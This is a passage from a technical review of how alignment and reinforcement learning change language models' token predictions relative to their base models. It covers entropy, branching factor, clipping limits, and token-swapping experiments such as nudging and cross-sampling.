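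More than half the flags would therefore be wrong, but a flagged position would still be about 32 times as likely to have shifted as an unflagged one (44% compared with 1.3%).

This result depends on the borrowed 6%, which comes from models with seven billion parameters on a broad mix of prompts, whereas the threshold figures seem to come from a model ten times larger on mathematics problems. The table shows how the estimate changes across the range Lin and colleagues give.

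| Assumed share of shifted positions | Shifted | Caught | Missed | False flags | False flags as a share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 12 | 3 | 21 | 64% |
| 6% | 18 | 14 | 4 | 19 | 56% |
| 8% | 24 | 19 | 5 | 14 | 42% |

The result depends even more on what counts as a change. Some false flags will be marginal positions, where the aligned model chose a different token that the base model ranked second or third. For Llama-2-7B, counting every different top token as a change raises the share of changed positions from 7.8% to 22.3%, or about 67 positions in 300. The 33 flags would then cover less than half of the changes, even if all of them were correct. A threshold of 0.5 catches most shifted positions, but it probably doesn't catch most of the positions where the top token changed.

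The base model was not necessarily confident at the missed positions either. Lin and colleagues show the two models' distributions after the words "two American comic book" in an answer about the creators of Superman. The base model gave "writers" 58%, the first token of "creators" 16% and "artists" 13%. The aligned model gave "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model was far from certain, with an entropy of over 1.2 nats, but its top-1 probability was too high for a threshold of 0.5 to flag the position. This position was marginal rather than shifted, and the aligned model's top two words were nearly tied, but a shifted position could be missed in the same way. To find out how often alignment overturns a confident prediction, researchers would need to separate missed positions with a top-1 probability of 0.55 from those with 0.99.

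### How much of the pattern is calibration?

Fei and colleagues connect their result to earlier evidence that base models are well calibrated, meaning that predictions they make with 70% probability, for example, are correct about 70% of the time. They reason that base models are less certain at tokens in the assistant's style because they have not been trained on alignment data.

But calibration would produce much the same curve even if alignment played no special role. The text in this experiment is the aligned model's greedy response, so the aligned model's top token is always the next token of the text. The two models therefore agree whenever the base model's top token matches that next token. If the base model were calibrated, its top token would be wrong at over 90% of the positions where its top-1 probability was below 0.1, whether the text was a chatbot's answer, a newspaper article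 or a novel.

The result still shows that the models differ. If alignment had changed nothing, the aligned model would have picked the base model's top token everywhere, even at the most uncertain positions. It is unclear whether the changes are more concentrated at uncertain positions than the differences between a base model and another competent writer would be. As with the experiments on compression and random seeds, the pattern may reflect how language models predict text rather than what alignment does to them.

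A calibration curve could also help researchers look for changes specific to alignment. Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 95% at a group of positions. It would be wrong at about 5% of them through ordinary error. If the aligned model chose a different token at 15%, the extra 10 percentage points would be evidence that alignment had changed confident predictions. Greedy text is more predictable than most human writing, so the best reference would be greedy text from a model further trained on unrelated material.

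Position in the response could also explain the correlation. The base model's uncertainty and the difference between the models both tend to be greatest at the start, so pooling all positions would produce a correlation even if the two measures were unrelated at any given position. A stricter test would compare uncertain and confident predictions at the same position in different responses.

### Why the aligned model's entropy is a poor guide

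Someone who has only the finished assistant might hope to use its own uncertainty instead. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, show why this would be misleading. They measured a quantity called the branching factor, which converts the average entropy per token into an effective number of choices:

$$B=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses of length $N$ to the prompt $x$. A branching factor of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at each step. Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled responses per prompt, mainly with Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, news and story writing. They kept only the most likely tokens in each distribution,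 which together held 90% of the probability.

Alignment made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller overall, which is a fall in entropy of about 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The reduction could be much larger at the start of a response, where the branching factor fell from about 12 to about 1.2. Twelve equally likely tokens would each have a probability of about 8%, which is in the range where Fei and colleagues found over 90% disagreement. A branching factor of 1.2 is roughly equivalent to one token having a probability of 95% and another having 5%.

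The largest differences Lin and colleagues found between the two models were also at the start of the response. A search for positions where the aligned model is uncertain would therefore tend to miss the opening, where alignment changed most. Searching for confident positions would work no better, because they make up most of the response and include all those where the base model was just as confident. The aligned model also stays uncertain at some changed positions, as it did between "artists" and "writers". A low $H_A$ may reflect a preference that training introduced or one that was already there, and telling which requires a comparison with the base model.

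Yang and colleagues measured each model on its own responses, so the prefixes differ beyond the first token and the comparison is not quite one of $H_B$ and $H_A$ at the same positions. However, the base model was highly uncertain at the start of text it had written itself, so its uncertainty there can't be due merely to reading an unfamiliar assistant's prose. The low branching factor of aligned models also makes the earlier studies' use of greedy text less worrying. When a model has little more than one plausible option at each step, sampling will often give the same tokens as greedy decoding.

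The branching factor usually fell as a response grew longer, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, with or without alignment. They conclude that models tend to become more certain as they condition on their own text, and that alignment separately lowers the level and steepens the early fall. This supports the concern about position, because a base model's uncertainty would decline along a response even without alignment.

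The size of the reduction depends on the training. It was smallest in the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released the intermediate models. In story writing with the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. With the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another series of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or a standard form of RLHF then lowered it to 2.17. Because the reduction varies this much, no single correction would recover the base model's entropy from the aligned model's.

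An average also doesn't show where the individual choices are. Yang and colleagues give the example of two models that write two-token texts. One has two equally likely tokens at each step, while the other has four at the first step and only one at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, though all of the second model's uncertainty is in its first token. Their results show that alignment makes models more certain, especially early on, but not which positions it changed.

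### Newer models and other kinds of training

Later work has repeated parts of these comparisons, mostly without measuring the base model's uncertainty. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same rank categories to models after SFT and after GRPO, a widely used RLVR method, on reasoning and mathematics problems.

| Study | Further training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
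| Lin and colleagues | SFT and RLHF (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| *The Imitation Game* | SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| *The Imitation Game* | GRPO | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The SFT result is close to the original result, although it came nearly three years later and used different tasks. GRPO changed far fewer tokens than SFT, so the finding that alignment changes about 6% of tokens does not hold for all aligned models.

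Two 2025 papers also found that the changes are concentrated near the start. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that base and instruction-tuned models differ less at later positions, and attributes this to the longer context, which gradually makes up for the missing training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted the tokens that the base model rated more probable than the aligned model did. For harmful prompts there were about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and 35 from the sixteenth onwards. For harmless prompts the numbers were 30 and 25.

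The study interprets these tokens as a sign that alignment training was incomplete. But probabilities must sum to one, so any training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others, and a high count could equally reflect a large and successful change. The aligned model also comes from a different release and was not trained from that base model, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with alignment.

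Most of the evidence that includes the base model's confidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and developers have since put more into the later stages of training. Fei and colleagues cite Llama 3 as an early case. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the aligned 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 with no examples in the prompt, while the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 41.4 with examples. Training that improves skill this much may change more than tone and format, and the Llama-2 figures may not show where those changes occur.

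This comparison needs probabilities from both models, which still rules out most leading commercial systems. Even services that host open models usually return probabilities for only a few tokens, and Fei and colleagues give five as the typical maximum. Five are enough to apply a top-1 threshold and to tell whether a token was among the base model's top three, but calculating entropy or KL divergence exactly requires running both models directly.

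## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

RLVR rewards correct answers, so it offers only weak evidence about values. *DAPO* (2025) describes a typical reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 if it doesn't, with a penalty for very long responses.

Researchers still have the best measurements for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many models trained with RLVR start directly from a base model, so the base model's entropy measures their uncertainty at the start of that training. Several groups have also released models trained from the same base model with different algorithms.

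The reward doesn't give extra weight to uncertain positions. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, and every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, every token in those 4 has an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the other 12 has −0.58, whether the token is part of a decisive reasoning step or a comma. If changes are still concentrated at uncertain positions, something else must be the cause, such as the softmax, sampling or the limits on each update.

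### Changes on text the base model wrote

Akgül and colleagues compared four pairs of base and trained models on the base model's greedy responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Three of the trained models were trained with GRPO and the fourth with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of a group average. They call a position "reranked" if the trained model's top token differs from the base model's but is among the base model's top five, and "shifted" if it is outside the top five.

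| Base model and training | Reranked | Shifted | Base entropy at reranked positions, relative to unchanged ones | Mean base rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 7.58 times | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 8.27 times | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 9.41 times | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 12.63 times | 2.25 |

Akgül and colleagues write that they observed no shifted positions in any pair, but their own table shows that 0.01% to 0.12% of positions shifted. The PPO model's rate was 0.12%.

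A token that replaces the base model's top-ranked token must have a base rank of at least 2, so the mean ranks are almost as low as possible. A mean of 2.14 implies that at least 86% of the replacements were the base model's second-ranked token, and the PPO model's mean of 2.39 implies at least 61%. The table therefore fits the theory, but compression or random noise might produce a similar one.

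The two Qwen2.5-7B models are useful to compare because they started from the same base model. PPO changed nearly four times as many positions as GRPO, but its entropy ratio was slightly higher, so its changes were not, on average, at more confident positions.

Akgül and colleagues go further and describe the changed positions as "precisely the high-entropy positions". Their figures do not support this. In responses sampled from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5.2% of tokens had entropy above 1.4 nats, while GRPO changed the top token at only 2.1% of positions in that model's greedy responses. Assuming the two kinds of text are similar, at least 59% of the positions above 1.4 nats kept their top token, even if every change occurred at one of them.

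Zhang and colleagues found a similar share of changes in a GRPO model that they trained directly from Qwen3-4B-Base. They used 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest, and text that both models had helped to write. The two models' top choices differed at about 4% of positions. Training also made the openings of responses less varied. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average, while the trained model, which typically began with "Alright", produced 3.2. The base model's varied openings show that it was uncertain at the start, so this change also fits the prediction.

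### Changes on text the trained model wrote

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues did the reverse, running the base model over the trained models' responses. They compared their main base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with one version trained by DAPO and another by SimpleRL, which uses GRPO. They sampled 32 responses to each problem in AIME 2024. The base model answered about 8% correctly, the SimpleRL model 26% and the DAPO model 45%.

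The JS divergence between the base and trained models was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Changes were also sparse on AIME 2025 and on graduate-level science questions. The same was true for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and for a Qwen3-8B model trained for almost twice as many steps as a smaller Qwen model in the same study. On average, divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

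Meng and colleagues then split positions at a JS divergence of 0.1 and looked at the base model's entropy in each group. Below 0.1, where training changed little, the base model was mostly confident but was uncertain at a noticeable share of positions. Above 0.1, SimpleRL's changes were mostly at uncertain positions, whereas DAPO's covered a wide range of entropy and included many positions where the base model had been confident.

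This is the strongest evidence from RLVR that training can alter confident predictions, and it comes from the model that improved most. The entropy results are histograms, so they don't give the share of changes below a particular entropy. Another measurement limits how often training could have replaced a token that the base model gave more than 99%, since any other token would then have had less than 1%. Under DAPO, the trained model's top token had a base probability below 1% at only about 5% of the strongly changed positions, and under SimpleRL at almost none.

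DAPO therefore overturned a 99% prediction at no more than about 5% of the strongly changed positions. At most 17% of all positions had a divergence noticeably above zero, so these overturned predictions occurred at fewer than 9 in 1,000 positions, or up to 34 in a response of 4,000 tokens.

The way Meng and colleagues calculated divergence also affects what counts as a change. To match how they sampled text, they first cut each distribution down to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.7. Suppose the base model gives two tokens 0.72 and 0.26, and the trained model gives them 0.68 and 0.30. After the cut, the base model keeps one token and the trained model keeps two, so the JS divergence is 0.12 although the original distributions are nearly identical. The cut can also hide a change. If both models give the same token more than 0.7, the divergence is zero, even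 if one gives it 0.75 and the other 0.99.

Changes remained sparse when divergence was estimated from full distributions. The spurious changes in the first example also occur only when the top probability is near 0.7, so they cannot explain changes where the base model was almost certain.

To see when the changes appeared in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Meng and colleagues compared the base model with checkpoints saved during DAPO training, using text from the final model. The largest divergences grew faster than the rest. The set of strongly changed positions moved towards the final set gradually at first, then quickly near the end, so an early checkpoint would have been a poor guide to which positions training would change most. The base model's entropy at each position was the same throughout, so it could not show which changes would come early or late.

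### How a higher clipping limit lets unlikely tokens grow

Clipping offers one explanation for DAPO's changes to confident predictions. It limits how far training can raise a token's probability before the model writes a new batch of responses. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability under the model that wrote the current batch. For a token in a correct response, with advantage $A>0$, training maximises

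$$\min\big(\rho A,\;(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A\big)$$

Once $\rho$ passes $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, this expression stops growing, and the token gets no further push from that response.

The usual value of $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.2. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. In practice, the tokens that reached the limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* therefore raised $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28. It kept the corresponding limit on decreases at 0.2, because loosening that limit would have pushed some tokens' probabilities to zero.

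The difference is small for a single batch but compounds over many. At the confident position in the four-token example, B starts at 0.02 and A at 0.96. Suppose B appears in correct responses in every batch and reaches the limit each time. After 14 batches, its probability would be $0.02\times1.2^{14}\approx0.26$ with the lower limit and $0.02\times1.28^{14}\approx0.63$ with the higher one, so B would overtake A only with the higher limit. Real training is less regular, since B will be missing from many batches and updates to other tokens also affect its probability.

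Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, once with an upper clipping limit of 0.28 and once with 0.2. With the higher limit, training changed the model's predictions at more positions, and a larger proportion of the strongly changed positions had low base entropy. It also more often promoted tokens that had very low probability under the base model.

Both of these models were trained on the same data without a KL penalty, so raising the clipping limit was enough by itself to move more of the changes to positions where the model was confident. Dropping the penalty may have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test that.

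With the lower limit, fewer positions changed, but the largest divergences were larger and the trained model had lower entropy. A likely reason is that the lower limit still lets probable tokens gain probability freely but restricts unlikely ones, so training mostly strengthens choices the base model already favoured. Some changes counted as "where the base model was unsure" may therefore be cases where training made the model more certain of the same choice.

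### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions

To test whether sparse changes are typical of further training, Meng and colleagues also applied SFT to Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it for five passes over 42,000 examples from a dataset of responses by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. SFT changed many more positions than DAPO did. Divergence was higher throughout the response, and SFT more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. Even so, SFT's strong changes were more concentrated at uncertain positions than DAPO's.

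This seems to conflict with the theoretical argument that SFT can overturn confident predictions. But a large gradient from one example needn't lead to a large change overall. If $d$ is the distribution of the tokens that actually follow a prefix in the training data, the average gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\,[\,p-e_y\,]=p-d$$

Suppose the base model assigns a token 96% probability, and the token appears 96% of the time in the data. The other 4% of examples produce large gradients, but the many small gradients in the opposite direction cancel them. SFT reverses a confident prediction only if the data consistently favour a different token at similar positions. For a base model that predicts ordinary text well, this may be rare in mathematical reasoning data and more common in safety data.

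SFT also promoted tokens that the base model had given a low probability more often than DAPO did. SFT's changes were mostly at high-entropy positions, where even plausible tokens can have a low probability, so this doesn't necessarily mean that it overturned confident predictions.

The text may exaggerate the result, because the SFT model had learned to write like DeepSeek-R1 and the base model may predict that style poorly.

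In a separate test, Meng and colleagues trained models by SFT and by reinforcement learning, with equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps, and measured how far the weights moved. SFT moved them 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning did in Qwen2.5-32B and 6.9 times as far in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This larger overall change may partly explain why SFT changed more token positions.

*The Imitation Game* also found denser changes after SFT than after GRPO. About a quarter of SFT's replacements came from outside the starting model's three most likely tokens, compared with about 4% of GRPO's.

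The comparison is limited because the starting models had already been through instruction tuning or had learned from a stronger reasoning model, so the ranks do not come from a base model. SFT also involved more training than GRPO, with about 1,500 steps rather than 190 and a learning rate five times as high. The study did not measure entropy, so it supports the finding that SFT changes more positions but cannot show whether the starting model was uncertain there.

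### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes a model where it is uncertain, while Meng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can also override confident predictions. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Akgül and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GRPO and PPO | DAPO and SimpleRL |
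| Text | Greedy responses from the base model | Sampled responses from the trained model |
| Problems | MATH-500 | Mainly AIME 2024 |
| What counts as a change | A different top token | JS divergence above 0.1 |
| Evidence on uncertainty | Ratio of average entropies | Distribution of entropies |

The choice of algorithm probably matters most. Akgül and colleagues took their two Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO from the SimpleRL project, which also supplied one of the models that Meng and colleagues studied. For SimpleRL, both groups found changes mostly at uncertain positions. This holds whether the base model or the trained model wrote the text, and for models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the pattern is unlikely to be just an effect of which model wrote the text. The apparent conflict comes from DAPO, which Akgül and colleagues did not include among their four pairs.

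The measures also differ in what they count as a change. At about 30% of the positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the base and trained models had the same top token, so Akgül and colleagues would have recorded no change there. Some of DAPO's changes at confident positions could be of this kind, with the top token losing much of its probability but remaining the most likely. This is plausible because raising the clipping limit left the trained model with higher entropy, but the published results do not show how common such cases are.

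A high ratio of average entropies can also hide changes at positions where the base model was confident. Suppose the base model's entropy averages 0.12 nats at unchanged positions and 1.00 at changed ones, a ratio of about 8.3. Every changed position might have an entropy close to 1, but the average would be the same if a quarter of them had an entropy of 0.05 and the rest 1.32. One change in four would then overturn a confident prediction. The ratios in the first study therefore can't rule out a minority of changes like those in the second.

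The text each study used could also contribute to the difference in their results. Zhang and colleagues counted the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response from their trained model and 0.3 times per response from the base model. Text from the base model therefore contains few of the passages in which a trained model rechecks its work, and the first study would miss any confident predictions that training changed in those passages. MATH-500 is also easier than AIME, so the base model may be confidently wrong less often on it.

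Comparing a DAPO model with its base model on both measures, using responses from each, would distinguish between these explanations. If DAPO's confident changes appeared only in the DAPO model's responses, searching the base model's responses would miss them at any entropy threshold.

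## Experiments that swap tokens between the two models

Comparing two models on a fixed text shows where training changed their predictions, but not which changes affect the answers. Swapping experiments test this second question by replacing some of the tokens one model generates with the other model's choices. If a few swaps raise the base model's accuracy to the aligned model's level, changes at those positions are enough to produce the improvement on that benchmark.

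In most of these experiments, swapping about a tenth of the tokens or fewer recovered most or all of the improvement from alignment. Choosing positions by the base model's uncertainty alone worked well in some cases but not in others. Some of this success follows from the design of the experiments, because a base model that takes the aligned model's token wherever the two disagree will produce the aligned model's answer.

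### Two rules for choosing positions

An uncertainty rule swaps a token when the base model's top-1 probability is low or its entropy is high. The replacement comes from a second model, but choosing where to swap requires only the base model. A divergence rule swaps a token when the two models' predictions differ, so both models must run at every position.

Only a rule that swaps tokens where the base model is uncertain tests whether that uncertainty is enough to locate the changes alignment makes. A rule based on divergence between the two models tests whether the changes matter, including those at positions where the base model is confident, which an uncertainty rule leaves unchanged.

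### Nudging a base model with a small aligned model

The decoding method that Fei and colleagues built, called nudging, uses an uncertainty rule.

1. The large base model writes until its top-1 probability falls below a threshold.
2. A small aligned model supplies the next word. Inserting whole words rather than tokens allows models with different vocabularies to work together.
3. The base model continues from the lengthened text until its top-1 probability falls below the threshold again.
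4. At each insertion, the small model also writes a few tokens ahead. If it ends the response within those tokens, the method keeps that ending and stops.

One test question asks how many of 43 students were not called back if 26 were. The base model, Llama-2-70B, answered 21 without showing its working. With nudging, the small model began the response with "Sure, I'd" and later inserted "So, let's". The base model then worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

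Fei and colleagues tested nudging on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives average scores.

| Family (large and small model) | Large base model | Small aligned model | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
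| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging beat both of the models it combined in every family, and slightly beat the large aligned model in two of them. The clearest case was a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of several words. The base model, Gemma-2-27B, solved 6.7% of these puzzles and the small aligned model solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. The small model could hardly have supplied the answers, so its words must have helped the base model use an ability it already had.

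The small model supplied about 10% of the final tokens on most benchmarks and about 5% with Gemma-2, mostly formatting markers and connecting words. Fei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other families because these values gave the best scores. When they varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 on three benchmarks, the share of inserted tokens rose slowly, and results stayed strong between 0.2 and 0.5, so picking the best-scoring threshold probably inflated the scores only a little.

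These thresholds are lower than the 0.5 that caught over 80% of shifted positions in the earlier comparison. Nudging therefore misses more of the shifted positions but still recovers the score, so a high score doesn't require finding every change.

### How much of the gain comes from the uncertain positions?

A base model can do badly on these benchmarks simply because it doesn't respond like an assistant. For the mathematics problems, Fei and colleagues took the last number in the response as the answer, so a base model that solves a problem and then goes on to write another question can be marked wrong. Nudging helps because the small model can end the response.

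A prompt alone can produce some of the same improvement. Fei and colleagues also gave the base models the three example conversations that Lin and colleagues had written, without inserting any words. This raised Gemma-2-27B's score from 12.4 to 59.8, over 80% of the gain from nudging, and Llama-2-70B's from 33.8 to 47.6, over half of the gain. OLMo's score fell to 16.2, partly because the prompt led the model to refuse harmless questions. On open-ended instructions, the prompt and nudging scored about the same. Much of nudging's benefit to Gemma-2 and Llama-2 may therefore come from signalling that the text should be an assistant's answer, which the first few words could do.

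Nudging also outperformed two methods that adjust the base model's predictions at every position. One averages the predictions of the large and small models. The other, proxy tuning, measures how alignment changed a small model's predictions and applies the same shift to the large model's. On 200 questions per benchmark, nudging's mean score with Llama-2 was 58.0, compared with 48.0 for averaging predictions and 53.2 for proxy tuning. Intervening at every position is therefore unnecessary, but none of these baselines inserts the small model's words at random positions or only at the start. Without such a control, it is hard to tell how much the uncertainty rule contributes.

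The small model doesn't need to come from the same family as the large one. When Llama-2-7B-chat nudged Gemma-2-27B, the pair solved 65.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for Gemma-2 alone and 25.5% for the Llama model alone. This result shows that uncertain positions are good places to steer a base model. It doesn't show that Gemma's own alignment made its changes at those positions, because Llama's alignment training had no connection with Gemma's.

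Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions. They report that nudging also made base models safer, but leave open how well it handles hallucination, human values, complex multi-part instructions, and skills added in later training. They also note that the method assumes a well-calibrated base model. If the base model is confidently wrong, the small model supplies no tokens to correct it.

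### Swapping in both directions

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and its two RLVR versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, using a method they call cross-sampling. One model writes the response, but both compute their predictions at each position. If the JS divergence between the predictions is above a threshold, the next token comes from the other model. They ran this in both directions, inserting the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses and the base model's into the trained model's.

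The table gives the results for AIME 2024. The counts leave out swaps that did not change the token.

| Model writing | Model supplying swaps | Tokens changed | Changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | above 44% |
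| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of tokens was enough to add or remove the whole gain from training. DAPO, which improved the model more, needed more swaps in both directions.

Meng and colleagues also limited the number of swaps, then let the first model finish the response alone. Accuracy changed gradually as they raised the limit. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, but no single swap accounted for most of the gain.

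Some recovery was certain from the design. With a threshold of zero, the second model would supply the token wherever the predictions differed at all, so the mixture would be identical to the second model. The informative result is how few swaps the experiment needed. Meng and colleagues prove a limit on how far the mixture can stray from the second model when the rule uses KL divergence. If the rule swaps wherever the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$, and $N_0$ is the number of positions it leaves alone, then

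$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{second}})\le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

The experiments used JS divergence, with a threshold of 0.03 for swapping SimpleRL's tokens into the base model's AIME 2024 responses. A KL threshold of 0.03 across 900 unswapped positions would limit the total divergence to 27 nats, which permits very different texts, so the limit doesn't explain the recovered accuracy. A better explanation is that the models' predictions are almost identical at most unswapped positions, far closer than the threshold requires.

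### Swaps can do harm of their own

On AIME 2025, reverse swapping lowered SimpleRL's accuracy below the base model's. SimpleRL scored 12.7% and the base model 5.3%, but SimpleRL with about 31 base tokens per response scored below 4%. If swapping only removed what training had added, accuracy should not fall below the base model's level. The drop below that level is small for a set of 30 problems, but it suggests that mixing two models can cause errors that neither would make alone.

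Meng and colleagues report that most of the base model's substitutes were plausible, and that some looked interchangeable with the original to a human reader. Even so, they gradually led to errors in the reasoning. A drop in accuracy after a swap therefore doesn't prove that the trained model's token was better in itself. The trained model may reason less well after a word it would not have produced, even if that word is equally sensible. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the same tokens with plausible alternatives from a third model of similar ability.

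On AIME 2025, inserting about 13 of SimpleRL's tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own. Meng and colleagues suggest that mixing the two models' tokens may avoid some of SimpleRL's failures, although such a small difference could also be due to chance.

They also compared the divergence rule with swaps at random positions, using DAPO on AIME 2024. For the same number of swaps, random swaps raised accuracy much more slowly, but that number included swaps that left the token unchanged. If the models' predictions differ as rarely in the mixed text as in DAPO's own responses, at most 17 of every 100 random swaps would fall where the predictions noticeably differ. With the divergence rule, about 68 of every 100 swaps changed the token. The comparison confirms that swaps help mainly where the models disagree, but it can't show whether disagreements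 at uncertain positions matter more than those at confident ones.

### Using entropy to choose the swaps

Akgül and colleagues tested both kinds of rule on the four pairs of models from their earlier comparison, using greedy responses to MATH-500. The base model wrote each response under one of three conditions.

- In the oracle condition, the trained model's token replaced the base model's token wherever the two disagreed.
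- In the random condition, the replacement was a random choice from the base model's 20 most probable tokens.
- In the entropy-gated condition, the trained model's token replaced the base model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, whether or not the two models disagreed.

The oracle matched the trained model's score exactly on every pair while changing 1.0–4.1% of tokens. This match is nearly guaranteed, because under greedy decoding a base model that receives the trained model's token at every disagreement reproduces the trained model's response word for word. Akgül and colleagues nevertheless treat it as evidence that these tokens cause the improvement. The result shows that the two models can choose different tokens at very few positions when given the same prefix, but it would be the same if all of these differences came at confident positions.

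Random replacement did no better than the base model, and often did worse. This shows that the choice of token matters, but it is little evidence about whether the choice of position does, because a random token from the top 20 can ruin a solution at almost any position.

The entropy-gated condition is more informative because it can fail to match the trained model. It intervened on 1.2–8.3% of tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, it matched the trained model's score exactly when training used GRPO and came close when training used PPO. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, it improved substantially on the base model but did not reach the trained model's score. The exact match was on the pair with the smallest gap between the base and trained models' scores. In Akgül and colleagues' benchmark results, training raised MATH-500 accuracy as follows:

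| Base model and training | Base model | Trained model | Gain in points | Entropy-gated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 58.6% | 65.6% | 7.0 | Matched the trained model |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 58.6% | 73.2% | 14.6 | Came close |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 29.8% | 49.6% | 19.8 | Improved, but fell short |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 51.4% | 74.6% | 23.2 | Improved, but fell short |

One reason may be that more disagreements give the gate more chances to miss one. Suppose the gate catches each disagreement with 90% probability. At the GRPO model's rate of about 1%, a 400-token response would contain 4 disagreements, and the gate would catch all of them 66% of the time. At the PPO model's rate of about 4%, there would be 16, and it would catch all of them only 19% of the time. A response with a missed disagreement can still reach the right answer, so the scores can be closer than the texts.

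The shortfalls mean that some of the changes that mattered were at positions with entropy below 1.2 nats. The base model was not necessarily confident there, since even a perfect tie between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, and the gate would skip it. A lower threshold would catch such ties but flag more positions. Researchers could test whether confident predictions were responsible by lowering the threshold in steps and seeing at what entropy the gap fully closes.

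None of the four pairs used DAPO. An entropy gate would probably recover less of the gain from DAPO because it would skip the confident predictions that DAPO changed.

### What a recovered score leaves out

The model writing the response continues from text that includes every earlier swap. In the basketball example, "So, let's" contains no arithmetic, but it led the base model to work through the problem before answering. After such a swap, the base model may choose later tokens on its own that would otherwise have needed swapping. A recovered score therefore shows that the swaps were enough, but not that they covered every change that could affect the answer.

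Swapped tokens can also bring in ability from the second model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, a large reasoning model takes over from a small base model for one token at a time, under a divergence rule. With the large model choosing about 8% of tokens, the small model recovered most of the large model's reasoning performance and outperformed its own post-trained version. Some of this gain may come from better mathematics at the hardest steps, since the large model is more than ten times the size of the small one. The result doesn't show that post-training the small model would have changed the same tokens. The experiments by Akgül and colleagues and Meng and colleagues avoid this problem because they pair models of the same size.

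Models with matching scores can also behave differently. One of the nudging benchmarks tests whether a model can tell if a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. Large aligned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%, and Llama-2-70B-chat scored 38.3%. With nudging, the base model scored 57.4%. Nudging scored higher because it did not reproduce the aligned model's behaviour, and an average over 11 benchmarks counts this difference in its favour. Nudging could also fail to reproduce a change that matters for safety, and the scores would not show this if the benchmarks don't measure that change.

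### Comparing the two rules directly

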